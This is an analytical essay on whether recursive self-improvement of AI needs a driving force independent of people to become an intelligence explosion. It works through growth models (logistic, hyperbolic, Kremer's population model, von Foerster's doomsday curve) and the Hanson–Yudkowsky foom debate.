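# Does recursive self-improvement need an independent driving force to become an intelligence explosion?

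## The argument that self-improving AI must become independent of people

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. An intelligence explosion is AI progress whose growth rate keeps rising because AI does a growing share of the research. An explosion is only one possible result of RSI, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. RSI could also speed up research somewhat and then slow down.

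The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them.

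Good (1959) had sketched the same step earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture. He proposed putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. At that point, he predicted, the "explosion" would occur, machines would take over science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. In the lecture, people stop doing this work as the explosion happens, and Good did not list their absence as a condition for it.

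In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later explained why the step repeats. He argued that a machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed it, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for its successor. The result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. That reasoning does not determine how long each machine takes to arrive, so the sequence alone does not guarantee that progress speeds up.

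Writers in 2026 disagree about what RSI means. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves with no people involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses it in the last sense, for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark has also distinguished a "maximalist" RSI of this kind from a "prosaic" one, in which only the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

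Anyone who defines RSI as full autonomy has already assumed that it needs independence from people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) leaves the question open by using the wide definition, under which people may do almost all of the work or none of it, and the gains may explode or quickly fizzle out.

### Four shapes of growth

If an AI system scores 100 on some measure of capability and its successor scores 150 a year later, four quite different futures could follow.

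| Shape | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 194 | Falls; the score never passes 200 |
| Slowing but endless | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | Falls; the score has no ceiling |
| Exponential | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | Stays at 50% a year |
| Faster than exponential | 100 | 150 | 240 | 408 | 734 | Rises: 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% |

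The system that gains 50 points a year reaches 1,000 in year 18 and keeps growing, while the one that levels off never reaches 200. These two patterns are easy to confuse because the percentage growth rate falls in both, and both look slow beside exponential growth.

Growth that is faster than exponential may or may not reach infinity at a definite date. Chalmers quotes an old example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI systems design the processors they run on. Their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, then after three. Infinitely many doublings fit inside four years, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. If the first doubling instead takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third and the next a quarter, growth still speeds up forever, but the times add up without limit,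 so the curve never reaches infinity at any date. Even so, thirty doublings, roughly a billionfold increase, fit into the first four years. According to Cunningham's survey, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones call growth without the singularity a "Type I" explosion and growth with it a "Type II" explosion.

In the equations, the modelled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone working in the field expects this of a real quantity, and treats that date as a deadline by which something outside the model must take over. A real process can still follow such a curve for a long time. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the human population took about 1,100 years to double from its size in the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

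So an intelligence explosion can end in a plateau. The plateau might be well below the limits of intelligence, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, and different explosions might stop at different levels. A process that raised AI capability a thousandfold at an increasing rate and then levelled off would still be an intelligence explosion.

### The argument, premise by premise

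Sceptics of the explosion often say that self-improving AI will level off unless it becomes a cause of progress in its own right. No single text appears to set that argument out whole. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. Growth that draws on a supply it does not replenish levels off.
2. AI progress draws on human labour, human ideas and human data, and does not replenish them.
3. AI progress therefore levels off for as long as it depends on people.
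4. An intelligence explosion can therefore come only from an AI that is causally independent of human input.

"Causally independent" here means that the improvement loop is autonomous: no step in it waits for human work, human judgement or new human data.

The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a claim similar to the one about supplies. It argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. An invasive species spreads rapidly until it covers the available territory. Biologists describe this growth with the logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Smartphone sales also grew explosively from 2010 until around 2015, when the market became saturated. But the example of the species fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because the species needs no help from people and still stops spreading.

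*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, gives a version of the argument that is closer to AI. If hardware and data become harder to find and acquire as a system grows more intelligent, each further improvement becomes more difficult, which would limit an intelligence explosion. This limit also comes from resources, regardless of who controls them.

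*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critique of warnings about existential risk, gives the plainest statement of the premise that AI progress depends on people. It attributes every major architectural breakthrough of 2023 to 2025 to human researchers. It adds that even where models improve through self-play or simulated evolution, people define the space of candidates and the test that selects among them. It then plots the falling error of AI models and takes the straight line as confirmation that progress depends entirely on resources that people control. This last inference is weak because the paper derives the line from trends in the inputs and calls its straightness a mathematical consequence of those trends. The line therefore cannot also show that nothing else contributed. The record of who made the breakthroughs shows that AI progress depended on people up to 2025, but does not establish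 that it must always do so.

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion hold a view similar to the conclusion that it requires AI to become independent of people. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) describes a common belief that machines will take over the design of smarter machines, after which the slowness of humans will no longer hold back their development. This belief concerns what happens after machines take over, and it doesn't rule out an explosion before then.

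The last line of the reconstruction also does not follow from the one before it. Levelling off rules out an explosion only if it happens before growth has accelerated much. If the ceiling is far above present capabilities, an explosion could happen before it is reached, even with people still involved. The argument therefore needs a premise that the ceiling is near, and the premise about unreplenished supplies does not establish that.

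### Two meanings of an "independent driving force"

"Independent driving force" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is a force outside the self-improvement loop that keeps driving it. The standard example is a growing workforce of human researchers. In a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that technology in this model cannot sustain even exponential growth with a constant population, but can with a growing one. The workforce is independent of AI if it would keep growing even if AI stopped improving.

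Or the phrase can mean that the AI is the force, and that it is independent of people.

Even if growth needs a continuing driving force, it does not follow that the force must come from the AI. One imaginary laboratory doubles its human staff every few years and uses AI only as a tool, so it has a strong outside driving force but no independent AI. Another is a sealed building with a fixed set of chips, where AI does all the research independently of people and without any outside driving force. According to the reconstructed argument, only something like the sealed building can produce an intelligence explosion. But the comparison with a population short of food fits the laboratory that keeps hiring equally well, because a hungry population grows again when someone delivers more food.

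An outside input is anything that drives AI progress but is not increased by it. A fixed team of researchers is an outside input, and so is a fixed stock of chips, even in a building with no people.

### What people supply

"Human input" covers three things that AI might come to do without at different times, or never.

The most obvious is research work, which Anthropic divides into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research proper, such as deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. In mid-2026 the company said that people still had the advantage in judgement: choosing problems worth working on, deciding whether to believe a result, and recognising when to abandon an approach.

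People also supply the training signal, the information a learning system uses to distinguish better outputs from worse ones. They rate answers, write the tests that a program must pass, and produce the text that models learn to imitate. AI systems can take over most of the research work while people still set the standard of success. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, teams of AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

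Some writers think that handing over the signal as well would be a mistake, because a loop that grades itself goes wrong. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes break apart into noise, and argues that recursive improvement needs variety in its input. *the singularity has an eigen limit* argues that a good signal is causally insulated from the model in training, meaning that the model cannot shape the verdicts on its own work. Human feedback often has that property, but not always. A frozen AI judge that learned from independent data may do better than human raters whose choices the model has heavily influenced. If that is right, the loop needs a signal independent of the AI rather than an AI independent of people, and it matters less whether a person provides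 that signal.

Self-improving AI also needs physical supplies, above all chips and electricity. Economists such as Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat computing power and research labour as separate inputs and ask how far one can substitute for the other. The reconstructed argument mentions labour, ideas and data but not chips, and this omission creates a problem. An AI could do all its own research and judge all its own results, yet still run on a stock of chips that its work does not enlarge. It would be causally independent in the sense defined above, but by the argument's opening premise it should still level off, because it draws on a supply it does not replenish.

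### Necessary, sufficient, and the difference between a plateau and a slowdown

The claim that independence is necessary means that no explosion can happen while people remain part of the loop. One coherent case of an explosion in which people still do something essential would refute it. Anthropic describes a possible case in which AI does most of the development work, people set directions and judge results, and the efficiency gains compound. Whether the gains could compound at a rising rate is disputed. METR's researchers leave the term RSI aside and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". The answer to that question depends on how much a better model speeds up the next improvement, and a loop that includes people could in principle pass or fail this test.

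Independence also comes in degrees. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham includes, distinguishes three. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can just barely keep a sector producing without people, "parity" when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. Between adequacy and supremacy, AI research could continue without people but would go better with them. Anyone who argues that independence is a requirement therefore has to specify whether AI must only be able to work without people or must already be doing so.

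A separate claim is that independence is sufficient for an explosion. Good comes close to this when he says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines can do the designing. Vinding quotes a similar argument from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that a machine improving itself also improves the intelligence that does the improving. He contrasts it with the software engineer Ramez Naam's reply that people already use their latest technology to design the next generation. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of chip design, where better chips run the design software more efficiently and no runaway has followed. Human engineers are still involved in chip design, so the example is evidence that feedback alone is not enough, but it leaves open what would happen without them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, raises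 a difficulty that would remain without them. A larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner, and shortages of computing power or growth in the resources needed to check results can hold back a loop that improves its own methods.

The remaining claim, the strongest of the three, is that AI progress reaches a ceiling without independence. Someone can reject this and still think that people will slow the loop down. Dependence on labour need not produce the same curve as dependence on data, because a stock of human text can run out, while a research team of fixed size delivers another year of work every year. In Anthropic's own scenario for a stall, which the company considers unlikely, progress levels off either because more computing power and data fail to produce good research judgement or because chips and energy fall short. *Don't Fear the Reaper* is sceptical,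 but it argues only that intelligence would grow "in a non-explosive way", and such growth can continue indefinitely.

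## The comparison with a population that runs out of resources

The comparison between self-improving AI and a population that runs out of resources has an exact mathematical form, the logistic equation. Thomas Malthus had described unchecked growth, in which a population grows by the same percentage every year, and had warned that dwindling resources would eventually curb it. According to Nautilus, the Belgian mathematician Pierre VerhulstQuantified this limit in 1838 by adding a term to the formula for unchecked growth.

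### The logistic curve

Let A be the size of a population, or the capability of an AI system, and let k be its growth rate when supplies are unlimited. Unchecked growth is then

dA/dt = kA,

where dA/dt is the amount that A gains per year. Verhulst's brake makes the growth rate fall in a straight line as the population fills its surroundings, from k when A is tiny to zero when A reaches some maximum K. The straight line with those two ends is k(1 − A/K), so

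dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

Biologists call K the carrying capacity, the largest population that the surroundings can support.

Suppose that k is 1 a year, K is 100 and the population starts at 1. The solution is A = 100/(1 + 99e^(−t)), so the population reaches half its ceiling when 99e^(−t) equals 1, after about 4.6 years. The table compares this population with one whose ceiling is a hundred times higher and one with no ceiling.

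| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 388 | 403 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

A logistic population's yearly gain rises until the population is halfway to its ceiling and then shrinks, which gives the curve its S shape. But its percentage growth rate falls from the start, no matter how high the ceiling is. An intelligence explosion requires a growth rate that keeps rising, so a logistic population never explodes. Choosing this curve as the model for AI therefore rules out an explosion before any particular resource, such as food, data or people, has been considered.

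### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

After one year the first two populations in the table differ by less than 2%, too little for a census with a 5% error to detect. The ceiling enters the equation only through the fraction A/K, which starts at 1% in one case and 0.01% in the other. Its effect becomes visible only once the population is a fair fraction of the ceiling's size, and by then the ceiling may be only a short time away. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold delays the halfway point by only 4.6 years.

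Acceleration is also hard to detect early. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled AI progress as a series of separate ideas and asked how many an observer must see to tell a steady stream from one that is speeding up. If each idea improves the software by 5%, and the feedback has the strength they assume for illustration, the observer needs roughly 45 ideas to tell the difference with a 5% risk of error. By then the software is about nine times as good as it was at the start. The model also assumes that the observer sees every idea and knows the original rate, which no real observer does.

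The philosopher Toby Ord concludes more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that measurements over a limited stretch of a curve can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. Such measurements are still evidence, but only weak evidence. So a record of smooth exponential growth in AI doesn't favour either a plateau or an explosion.

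### A population that raises its own ceiling

The logistic curve levels off because K stays put. Farmers clear land and invent better ploughs, and their carrying capacity goes up. Suppose that a population always manages to keep its ceiling at twice its own size, so that K = 2A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/2A) = kA/2.

In this case the population grows exponentially without end, at half the unchecked rate, and is always half as large as its surroundings could support. If k is 1 per year, the population doubles about every 1.4 years.

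Growth may still stop if the ceiling K rises more slowly than the population A. If K is ten times the square root of A, a population of 1 has a ceiling of 10 and a population of 25 has a ceiling of 50, but at 100 the population reaches its ceiling and stops growing. If an outsider raises K by 10% a year, the population ends up growing by 10% a year, just below its ceiling. Growth needs an independent driving force in this last case, but not when K = 2A.

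None of these populations explodes, though. The term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so the growth rate cannot exceed k, no matter how fast the ceiling rises. To explode, a population has to raise k as well.

### The human population

For most of history, people seem to have done that. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explains how. He assumes that technology limits the population, as Malthus thought, so that the number of people grows in step with what their tools and crops can support. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Since an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it, twice as many people means technology that improves twice as fast. Putting the two assumptions together, the growth rate of the population is proportional to the population itself:

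dP/dt = cP²,

where P is the number of people and c is a constant. Kremer contrasts this with the logistic pattern for animals, in which the growth rate falls as numbers rise. His data show a rise for almost twelve thousand years.

| Year | People (millions) | Yearly growth in the period that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
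| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across Kremer's series, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. The oldest figures come from archaeology and are rough, but he points out that random errors in them would tend to hide such a relationship rather than create it.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, and their technology ranked in the same order. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle. On Flinders Island the last inhabitants died out some 4,000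 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, Kremer calculates, this ranking would have had a 1 in 120 chance of occurring. But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. His simple model also predicts far fewer people in the Americas than lived there.

Flinders Island matters for the argument about AI because its people depended on nobody outside the island. Their loop still failed, apparently because it was too small.

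Kremer's model holds the amount of land fixed, which makes land an outside input. Population growth still sped up for millennia, because new ideas let the same land feed more people. The first premise of the reconstructed argument implies that growth should have levelled off instead.

### The curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Kremer was building on a stranger paper. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began from the logistic curve and accepted that it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Such creatures compete, so crowding hurts them. People can talk to each other and form coalitions, and the three engineers proposed that a larger coalition copes better with nature and therefore grows faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

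P = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The typical error was about 7%. On this curve, each doubling takes roughly half the time left before 2026.87, so the curve has a finite-time singularity at that date. The date corresponds to 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke and notes that the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

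The authors had some reason for confidence in the curve itself. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula also kept working for decades after publication. For 1990 it gives about 5.0 billion people, close to Kremer's figure of 5.3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016. It gives about 17 billion people for 2016, but when the predicted date arrived a decade later, the actual population was only a little over 8 billion.

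Food had not run out. Von Foerster and his colleagues had not expected it to, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". In Cohen's account, they had left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. This is a little unfair, since their paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the birth rate down to slightly more than two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday date and thought that society would come to regulate its own numbers. But the formula had no term for such regulation. Births have since fallen so far that humanity is probably below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation replaces itself, according to an analysis in IFLScience's *Has The World Already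 Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

Kremer's fuller model explains why the slowdown came when it did. Technology kept improving faster and faster, but people can have children only so fast, so income per person eventually rose. Extra income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low but fewer when they are high, perhaps because education takes longer and a parent's time is worth more. Once the feedback loop had raised incomes past that turning point, growth slowed because extra wealth no longer produced extra people.

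So the human case is a poor precedent for AI levelling off because it runs out of resources. Population growth accelerated on a fixed supply of land, and it slowed for a reason that had little to do with resources. A company that runs AI researchers on chips also doesn't have to wait for anyone to be born or to want children. In *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity projected for 2026, and that AI might revive the feedback loop by converting money into researchers.

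The comparison should also make optimists cautious. A formula that fitted nearly two thousand years of data, and then the next thirty, failed because it left something out. Models of AI progress leave things out too. For example, the people who pay for the chips could decide to stop. Human history also can't settle whether an explosion requires independence from human labour, because humanity never relied on another species to invent things for it.

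### Other routes to a plateau

AI could still level off for reasons unrelated to populations. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain little. If each gain is half the size of the last, he writes, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. The levelling-off row in the earlier table of growth shapes is a series of this kind, with a start of 100 and a first gain of 50.

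The arithmetic is sound if the first gain is no more than half the starting level, as it is there. But the limit depends heavily on the assumption that each gain is half the last. If each gain is 90% of the last, the same system approaches 600, and at 99% it approaches 5,100. Gains can even shrink forever without producing a ceiling. If the second gain is half the first, the third a third of the first, the fourth a quarter of the first and so on, the system passes 200 in the fourth round and eventually passes any number, though it needs tens of millions of rounds to reach 1,000. Walsh offers halving as an illustration, not a measurement. His evidence is that AI systems have often improved quickly at first and then stalled, which shows that returns diminish but not how fast.

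He also argues that intelligence itself may have limits. Physical laws such as the speed of light constrain any machine, and some mathematical problems are beyond every computer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead. A lower ceiling is the most intelligence that the available matter and energy can support, since the solar system has one star and the galaxy some 200 billion. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what a given chip could do. Training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. The first AI in the chain may also have some flaw that stops the climb before it reaches any of these limits.

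Nobody can raise the ceiling set by physics, but researchers might replace silicon or neural networks with something better, which would raise K, as happened for the farmers. Of these limits, only the shortage of data has much to do with people, so independence from people would not lift the others.

Some plateaus also result from the scale used to measure progress. If three successive systems fail at one task in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000, their success rates are 90%, 99% and 99.9%, which looks like levelling off. But the average number of tasks they attempt per failure grows tenfold each time. Ord makes the same point about reliability, where one measure can go to infinity as the other reaches 100%.

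Steve Newman observes in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that no recursive process in the Earth's history has ever spiralled completely out of control. Teachers teach other teachers, for example, yet education hasn't done so. Facebook's early research spending went into core features and had a huge payoff, but it later spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, a virtual world, for little return. Newman also imagines a factory that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing. It pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, which is too slow for the savings to fund faster and faster research.

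The factory is the best of these examples because it shows that a loop dies out only if each round yields too little to support the next. The others depend on particular limits that may not apply to AI. Newman explains the teachers example by saying that human intelligence caps how well anyone can teach, but AI research might remove that limit.

It is also hard to tell when one S-curve has ended and another has begun. Writing in the time of GPT-4, Newman expected generative AI to flatten well short of superhuman general intelligence, and rapid progress to resume only with additions such as memory and iterative exploration. Li and colleagues describe a September 2026 proof by an OpenAI system that the equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. The old curve may never have flattened, or a new one may have begun. Newman thought a series of S-curves more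 likely than a single one, and a series can keep climbing as long as new curves follow.

### When the ceiling is far away

Even a ceiling that nobody can move leaves room for an explosion first, if it is far enough away. To see how much the distance matters, put Verhulst's brake on Kremer's accelerating growth instead of on Malthus's steady growth:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K).

The growth rate is now kA(1 − A/K), which rises until A reaches half the ceiling K, then falls. For a system that starts at 1 with a ceiling of 100, the growth rate peaks at about 25 times its starting value. With a ceiling of 10,000, it peaks at about 2,500 times. With a ceiling of 2, it never rises, because the system starts at half the ceiling. Walsh's conclusion that AI might at most double is therefore a real objection to an explosion, but it isn't enough to claim that every curve eventually flattens.

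The dispute is then about how far present systems are from the limit on intelligence. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit is far beyond it. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, without runaway improvement, which implies a limit somewhere above human intelligence. Newman guesses that if progress does stall, it will stall at a level only modestly superhuman. He concedes that even this would have profound consequences.

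## What changes when the AI does its own research

Kremer's farmers kept improving their tools, but their brains stayed much the same. In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this makes human history a poor guide to self-improving AI, because an AI could also improve the intelligence that does the inventing. He made the case in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in an AI's capability.

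Yudkowsky divides the past into two stages. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, while natural selection itself stayed about as powerful as before. Human brains then produced knowledge, which grew exponentially or a little faster because science and specialised professions helped people find more of it, but the design of the brain hardly changed. In both stages, a roughly constant force acted on something other than itself. An AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would end that separation by improving the system that does the research.

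He expresses the change as a switch from one equation to another. If a constant force produces progress y = F(t), where t is time, then making the product into the force gives

dy/dt = F(y).

When the AI does its own research, steady progress, y = mt, becomes dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. This change doesn't always produce an explosion. If progress originally follows the square root of time, the new equation is dy/dt = √y. Starting from zero, its solution is y = t²/4, which grows forever at a falling percentage rate. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations.

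### Spending the interest or reinvesting it

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the idea with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. He spends the $500. His income has risen only to $100,500 a year, but he thinks he is exploiting recursion because his earnings have raised his earning power.

Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. His holdings grow by 4% a year. After 50 years he has about $711,000 in bonds, which earn him about $35,500 a year. If he had spent all the interest, he would still have $100,000 and would earn $5,000 a year.

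Yudkowsky distinguishes a strong loop from a weak one by imagining that a bond investor finds $10,000. If the investor buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference to his income. If he always invests half of any money he finds, the windfall immediately adds $250 a year to his income, and more later as he reinvests the interest. The equivalent test for AI is to increase its capability from outside and see whether the rate of progress rises.

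A self-optimising compiler fails this push test. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. It can process its own code without anyone's help and become, say, 50% faster. But the faster version applies the same rules as the old one, so when it processes its own code again it produces the same program, and the improvement stops after one round. Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond. A computer a hundred times as fast would only produce the same program sooner.

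### Using computers and running on them

Tim Tyler, one of Yudkowsky's readers, pointed out that chip engineers use computers and concluded that Moore's law was already recursive. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which Yudkowsky treats loosely as a doubling of computing power every 18 months. Yudkowsky applied the push test to Intel by imagining that its engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them. He guessed that the doubling time would change by about a month either way.

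A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, replied that this was wrong. The company relied on physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and computing power usually limited how good those simulations were. He estimated that Intel could go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. But making the transistors smaller required a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not speed up, so he cautiously assumed no gain there. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on simulation.

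The correction weakens the example but makes the test more useful, because it shows that the test has to measure progress at the end of the whole process. A push can make one step a hundred times faster without speeding up the next.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers ran on the chips themselves, as software copies of human minds. So did everyone else, including their customers and investors, and robots sped up to match. Each improvement in the chips would now make the engineers think faster. Let y be the amount of time that the engineers experience, and let computing speed be e^y, so that it grows exponentially with the time they spend on research. Faster chips also give them more experienced time per calendar year, so

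dy/dt = e^y, and therefore y = −ln(T − t).

This reaches infinity at date T, as in the processor example Chalmers quotes. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster in calendar time. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic, and not even very interesting, because it makes researchers faster but no smarter.

The same scenario shows why independence does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose ordinary engineers would have been unable to make chips faster from 2020 until a hard-won breakthrough in 2030. Engineers who run on the chips would face the same ten-year stall by their own clocks. The stall would last 57 days by the calendar if they think 64 times as fast as ordinary people, compared with the full ten years if they think at ordinary speed. In both cases, the engineers' thinking doesn't speed up during the stall, because their chips don't improve.

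Replacing the copied engineers with AI researchers doesn't change the arithmetic. Although no step in their work requires a person, the growth rate still drops to zero until they find the breakthrough, and it stays at zero if there is none to find. Yudkowsky told Hanson that a loop of this kind "can bottleneck for a billion years" when its output is flat or bounded.

### Does a closed loop have to fizzle or explode?

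Yudkowsky nevertheless argued that recursive self-improvement should either level off or accelerate explosively, because small differences in the returns multiply when a chain of improvements feeds back into its own start. Progress at a comfortable human pace would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", a target he compared to a keyhole.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* sorts the possible outcomes with the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability and the power p sets the strength of the feedback. In the table, A starts at 1 in each loop and k is 0.5 a year.

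| Power p | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite | – |

Exponential growth does require a power of exactly 1 in this family. But any power from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives growth that slows in percentage terms without ever levelling off. These loops don't explode, so a choice between fizzling and exploding groups them with the compiler, which stops improving after one round, even though they keep improving indefinitely.

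Yudkowsky could answer that his claim was about human timescales. If k were 500 instead of 0.5, a loop with a power of 0.5 would raise capability about 63,000-fold in the first year, which would look like an explosion to anyone living through it. That is a fair point, but it makes his claim depend on the value of k, which he doesn't estimate in his argument.

His evidence against diminishing returns comes from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times, yet human tools are vastly better than a chimpanzee's. Brains apparently didn't become harder and harder for natural selection to improve on the way to human intelligence. This is some evidence that improving intelligence doesn't become prohibitively difficult below the human level. It is only weak evidence about what happens above that level,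 or about how hard researchers will find it to improve neural networks.

Yudkowsky expected a newly built AI to "almost immediately flatline" if it had to improve itself alone, so he thought people would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to further ones.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team with that aim for years. The team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would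 have made the plan succeed, because building good tools also takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson concluded that what remains to be shown depends on how "recursive" is defined. If it means a loop of factors that each help the next, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates, and he knew of loops that don't. If it means accelerating growth, the open question is whether a particular scenario, such as the engineers on their chips, is recursive. He added that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models usually include. He didn't list them in that comment, but such models normally include workers and capital, and the engineers' story leaves out how long it takes to build another chip factory.

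Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were like a bond with a low coupon, because they made his team a little better at engineering but not by enough to produce the next improvement much sooner. He treated recursion as a difference between two versions of a system, not a property that a single system has or lacks. For Intel, he thought the useful question was whether much better or much worse computers would change its progress tremendously or only slightly. Hanson asked where "tremendous" begins, and said he could see how to define it in a very simple model but not in a realistic one.

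Hanson was right to ask for a dividing line, because the bondholder passes the push test even though his wealth always grows at 4% a year. A windfall permanently raises his income but not that growth rate. Passing the test shows that a loop sustains itself, which isn't enough for an intelligence explosion.

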